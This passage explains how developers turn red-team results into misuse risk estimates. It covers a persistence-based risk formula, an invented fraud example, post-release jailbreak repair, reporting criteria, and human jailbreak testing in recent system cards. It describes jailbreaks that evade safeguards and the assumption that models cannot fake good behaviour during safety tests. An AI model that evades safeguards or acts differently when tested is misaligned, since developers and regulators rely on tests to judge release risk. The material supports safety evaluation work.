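The developer starts with the risk that exists without the assistant. Experts on the threat estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how long people are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after spending that long. The yearly risk is then

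R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after t hours, and f(t) describes how many people would spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt.

Next, the developer repeats the calculation for an assistant without safeguards. The experts raise p(t) to reflect the model's help, using tests of what the model can do.

The red team's results come in at the third step. Red teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that the experts consider representative. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer, and records how long each person takes. This gives E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Misusers then make the same progress as before, but later:

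p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests per hour that a misuser would make to the unprotected assistant. Suppose someone who asks a question every two hours (Q = 0.5) has a 10% chance of success after 50 questions, or 100 hours. If evading the safeguards for those 50 questions takes another 40 hours, they reach the same 10% after 140 hours, provided they don't give up before then.

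Clymer and colleagues measure the time lost to account bans separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time attacking. The developer lets the red teamers keep their accounts but tells them when it would have banned them. For each of these bans, it adds the time that another team needed to get a new account to the time spent attacking. For example, 25 hours of attacks plus three bans at five hours each would make 40 hours.

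Finally, the developer subtracts the existing risk from the risk with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the release would add.

Applied literally, the formula could make a very well-protected assistant appear to reduce crime, because it assumes that misusers keep using the assistant even when a search engine would serve them better. When applying the formula, a developer should therefore never set the chance of success with the protected assistant below the chance without AI.

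### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like an assistant's help with fraud. Getting help takes an hour if the assistant has no safeguards and 40 hours if it has them. Of the 1,000 people, 50% would spend an hour to get help and 5% would spend 40 hours. Without the assistant, 20 of the 1,000 would succeed at fraud. The assistant's help raises a person's chance of success by eight percentage points.

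| Situation | People who get the help | Successful frauds | Frauds the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 500 | 60 | 40 |
| Safeguards that take 40 hours to evade | 50 | 24 | 4 |
| Same safeguards after someone publishes a method that works in an hour | 500 | 60 | 40 |

The safeguards prevent 36 of the 40 added frauds, or 90%, until the method becomes public. After that they prevent none.

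If the developer sets a limit of ten added frauds a year, it can calculate how wrong its estimates could be before the release exceeds that limit. Ten added frauds correspond to 125 people getting help, so the release stays within the limit if no more than 12.5% of would-be misusers would spend 40 hours. If the true share is 5%, a published method could work for up to two months of the year without breaking the limit, since 10/12 × 50 + 2/12 × 500 = 125. A regulator should ask for break-even figures like these, because it is easier to judge whether 12.5% is plausible than to estimate the true share.

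Doubling the number of would-be misusers, the damage per fraud or the uplift per person would double the added harm. But none of these inputs affects the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent. That share depends on how many people would persist for 40 hours, so persistence is the most important input for judging the safeguards.

### How long misusers would persist

Two points on the persistence curve aren't enough. Suppose the developer improves the safeguards so that evading them takes 80 hours. If willingness to continue falls exponentially, about 5 of the 1,000 people will still get through. If it follows a power law, in which a few people are extremely persistent, about 32 will:

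- exponential: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1^(79/39) ≈ 5
- power law: 1,000 × 0.5 × 80^(−0.624) ≈ 32

Both curves fit the original figures of 50% at one hour and 5% at 40 hours. Of the 50 people who would have got through at 40 hours, the improvement stops about 45 under the first curve but only about 18 under the second, and red teaming can't show which curve is right.

Clymer and colleagues survey experts to estimate how long attackers will keep trying. Contests can't replace the experts' judgement, because red teamers stop when a prize seems out of reach. Decoys and misuse reports can't replace it either, because decoys mostly record automated scripts and misuse reports leave out the people who were never caught.

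How long a misuser is willing to persist also depends on what they stand to gain. Someone who expects the assistant to save 200 hours of work has good reason to spend 40 hours on a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expects many adversaries to try to bypass the safeguards on its Fable 5 model because the model's abilities are so valuable to them. Experts' estimates of persistence for a weaker model may therefore be too low for its successor.

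Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They add that developers can choose cautious values, though too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their argument is reasonable if the developer publishes results for a range of persistence curves, because a single risk figure would hide the uncertainty.

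### From evading a safeguard to causing harm

A misuser who gets an answer may still fail to use it, and uplift trials have produced very different results for laboratory work and for problems solved on a computer. Uncertainty in a trial's results also makes the harm estimate used in the decision uncertain. If the eight-point uplift in the example had an interval from 1 to 15 points, the protected assistant would add between 0.5 and 7.5 frauds a year.

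The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But the assistant might also lead more people to try, or help them steal more from each victim. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Here, the developer could use higher values for the number of attempts and the damage in the scenario with the assistant.

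Crimes that need very little help from an AI system are a harder problem for the safety case, which suits projects that take weeks and many requests. A fraudster, for example, may need only one convincing email. Clymer and colleagues agree that their argument is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm.

If there are many routes to harm, one suggestion is to test a task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If red teamers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with anything worse. But an email assistant might never pass such a test, since a fraudulent request to update bank details can read exactly like a genuine one.

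Expert judgement is also the main evidence for several other claims in the case, including that the test requests are representative and that the model's inputs are cautious. The case assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as after release, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That judgement was about the models of the time, so a developer would need new evidence for each new model.

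### Finding and repairing a break

In the safety case, red teaming continues after release. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, lets its red team search social media and black markets for them, and buys any that a novice might be able to afford. It retrains its filters and the assistant on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

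Clymer and colleagues tested whether making repairs within a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because misusers still needed a long time to complete their projects. The developer would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak and one month for repairs. A small group that kept its method private might well go unnoticed for longer than two months.

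Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long for harm that takes only days. In the fraud example, people could use a published method the same day. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. If news coverage attracted another 1,000 people who were equally willing to persist, the number getting help would rise to 1,000 instead of 500.

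Repairs can be quick once a developer knows what to fix. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and a jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That is within the safety case's one-month limit, but the 99% applies only to the known technique. Developers who let people download a model's weights can't make such repairs, because they can't update or withdraw the downloaded copies.

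### What a report must state

Outsiders can check a developer's argument only if the developer publishes enough detail about its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test of a dangerous model could still get a perfect score.

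The standard isn't sufficient for red-team exercises or uplift studies, though many of its criteria also apply to them, and an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift. A developer that uses human studies to support a release should report at least the following:

| Subject | What to state | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were, their skills and experience with AI, and how the developer recruited them | Whether real misusers are likely to be more capable |
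| Incentives | Pay, bonuses, time allowed and time each person spent | Whether participants tried hard enough |
| Model version | Whether it was the released version and, if not, how its abilities differed | Whether the result applies to the product |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how much effort went into evading them | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or strong safeguards |
| Power | The uncertainty of the result, and how large an effect the study could have missed | Whether "no significant uplift" is reassuring |
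| Unpublished details | What the developer left out, and which independent body has seen it | Whether anyone outside the company has checked the missing evidence |

Clymer and colleagues would also consider conflicts of interest. Red teamers who own shares in the developer, or would otherwise profit from the release, have an incentive not to find problems.

Some secrecy is justified. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: data containing safety-critical information, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for leaving out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report what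 it has seen.

STREAM also asks developers to report which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered those results before testing. In the fraud example, the developer could commit to postponing the release if any red teamer finds a universal jailbreak in less than 40 hours. Without such a commitment, it could respond to a jailbreak found in 20 hours by deciding that 20 hours is enough. The report should also state how long the safety team had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion.

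### Human evidence in system cards

Developers publish much of this evidence in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. SC Media, a security news outlet, summarised the human testing in the card for Fable 5. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They found two jailbreaks for particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more "dual-use" (having legitimate as well as harmful uses). A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which worked.

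The safety case should include each person's hours as well as the total of 1,000. Even if 25 people worked 40 hours each and all failed, up to about 11% of similar people might still succeed in 40 hours. Scripts probably made many of the attempts, since the average was 100 an hour.

In another test, the company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with an older model, Opus 4.8, behind Fable's safeguards. The company failed, but stronger models are better at understanding disguised requests, so a disguise that got past the filters but confused Opus 4.8 might have worked on Fable 5.

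Within weeks of these results, a technique emerged that was serious enough to prompt export controls. The bounty may have been well run, but its clean record poorly predicted what a much larger group of people would find after release.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate case in which a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A developer can avoid some of these disputes by defining what counts as a break before testing. The definition is especially important for Fable 5 because, as Anthropic explains in the card, requests that trigger its cyber filters go to Opus 4.8 instead. A user might therefore get an answer about hacking without having evaded the filters. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the next version,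 Fable 5.1. That finding depends on how the company defines "critical" and how hard people looked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers fixed jailbreak tests, attacks over several messages and prompt injection. OpenAI concludes that the model is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, and automated red teaming. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This is a good use of human discoveries because it catches old weaknesses that reappear, but it can't reveal new ones.

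OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If requests were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get past Astra's refusals, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but a person could send 12 requests in a few minutes. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring add protection that this figure doesn't measure. For the safety case to cover the whole system, OpenAI would need to measure how long people take to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring together.

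A report should state which safeguards were on, as a test of a later model in the series illustrates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions with all their safeguards, with the separate biological filters off, and with no biological safeguards. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Versions with all their safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI's updated model refused every request in that test, even with the filters off.

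SecureBio found the weakness with a benchmark, so the test doesn't estimate how long a human attacker would take. According to the published dates, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, which gave OpenAI four days to act on it before the public release.

A developer can make different deployment decisions for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes releasing one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. For Fable, the developer needs to know how long misusers would take to evade the safeguards. For Mythos, it also needs to know how easily a misuser could pass the application process or steal an approved user's account. A separate group of red teamers could test this.
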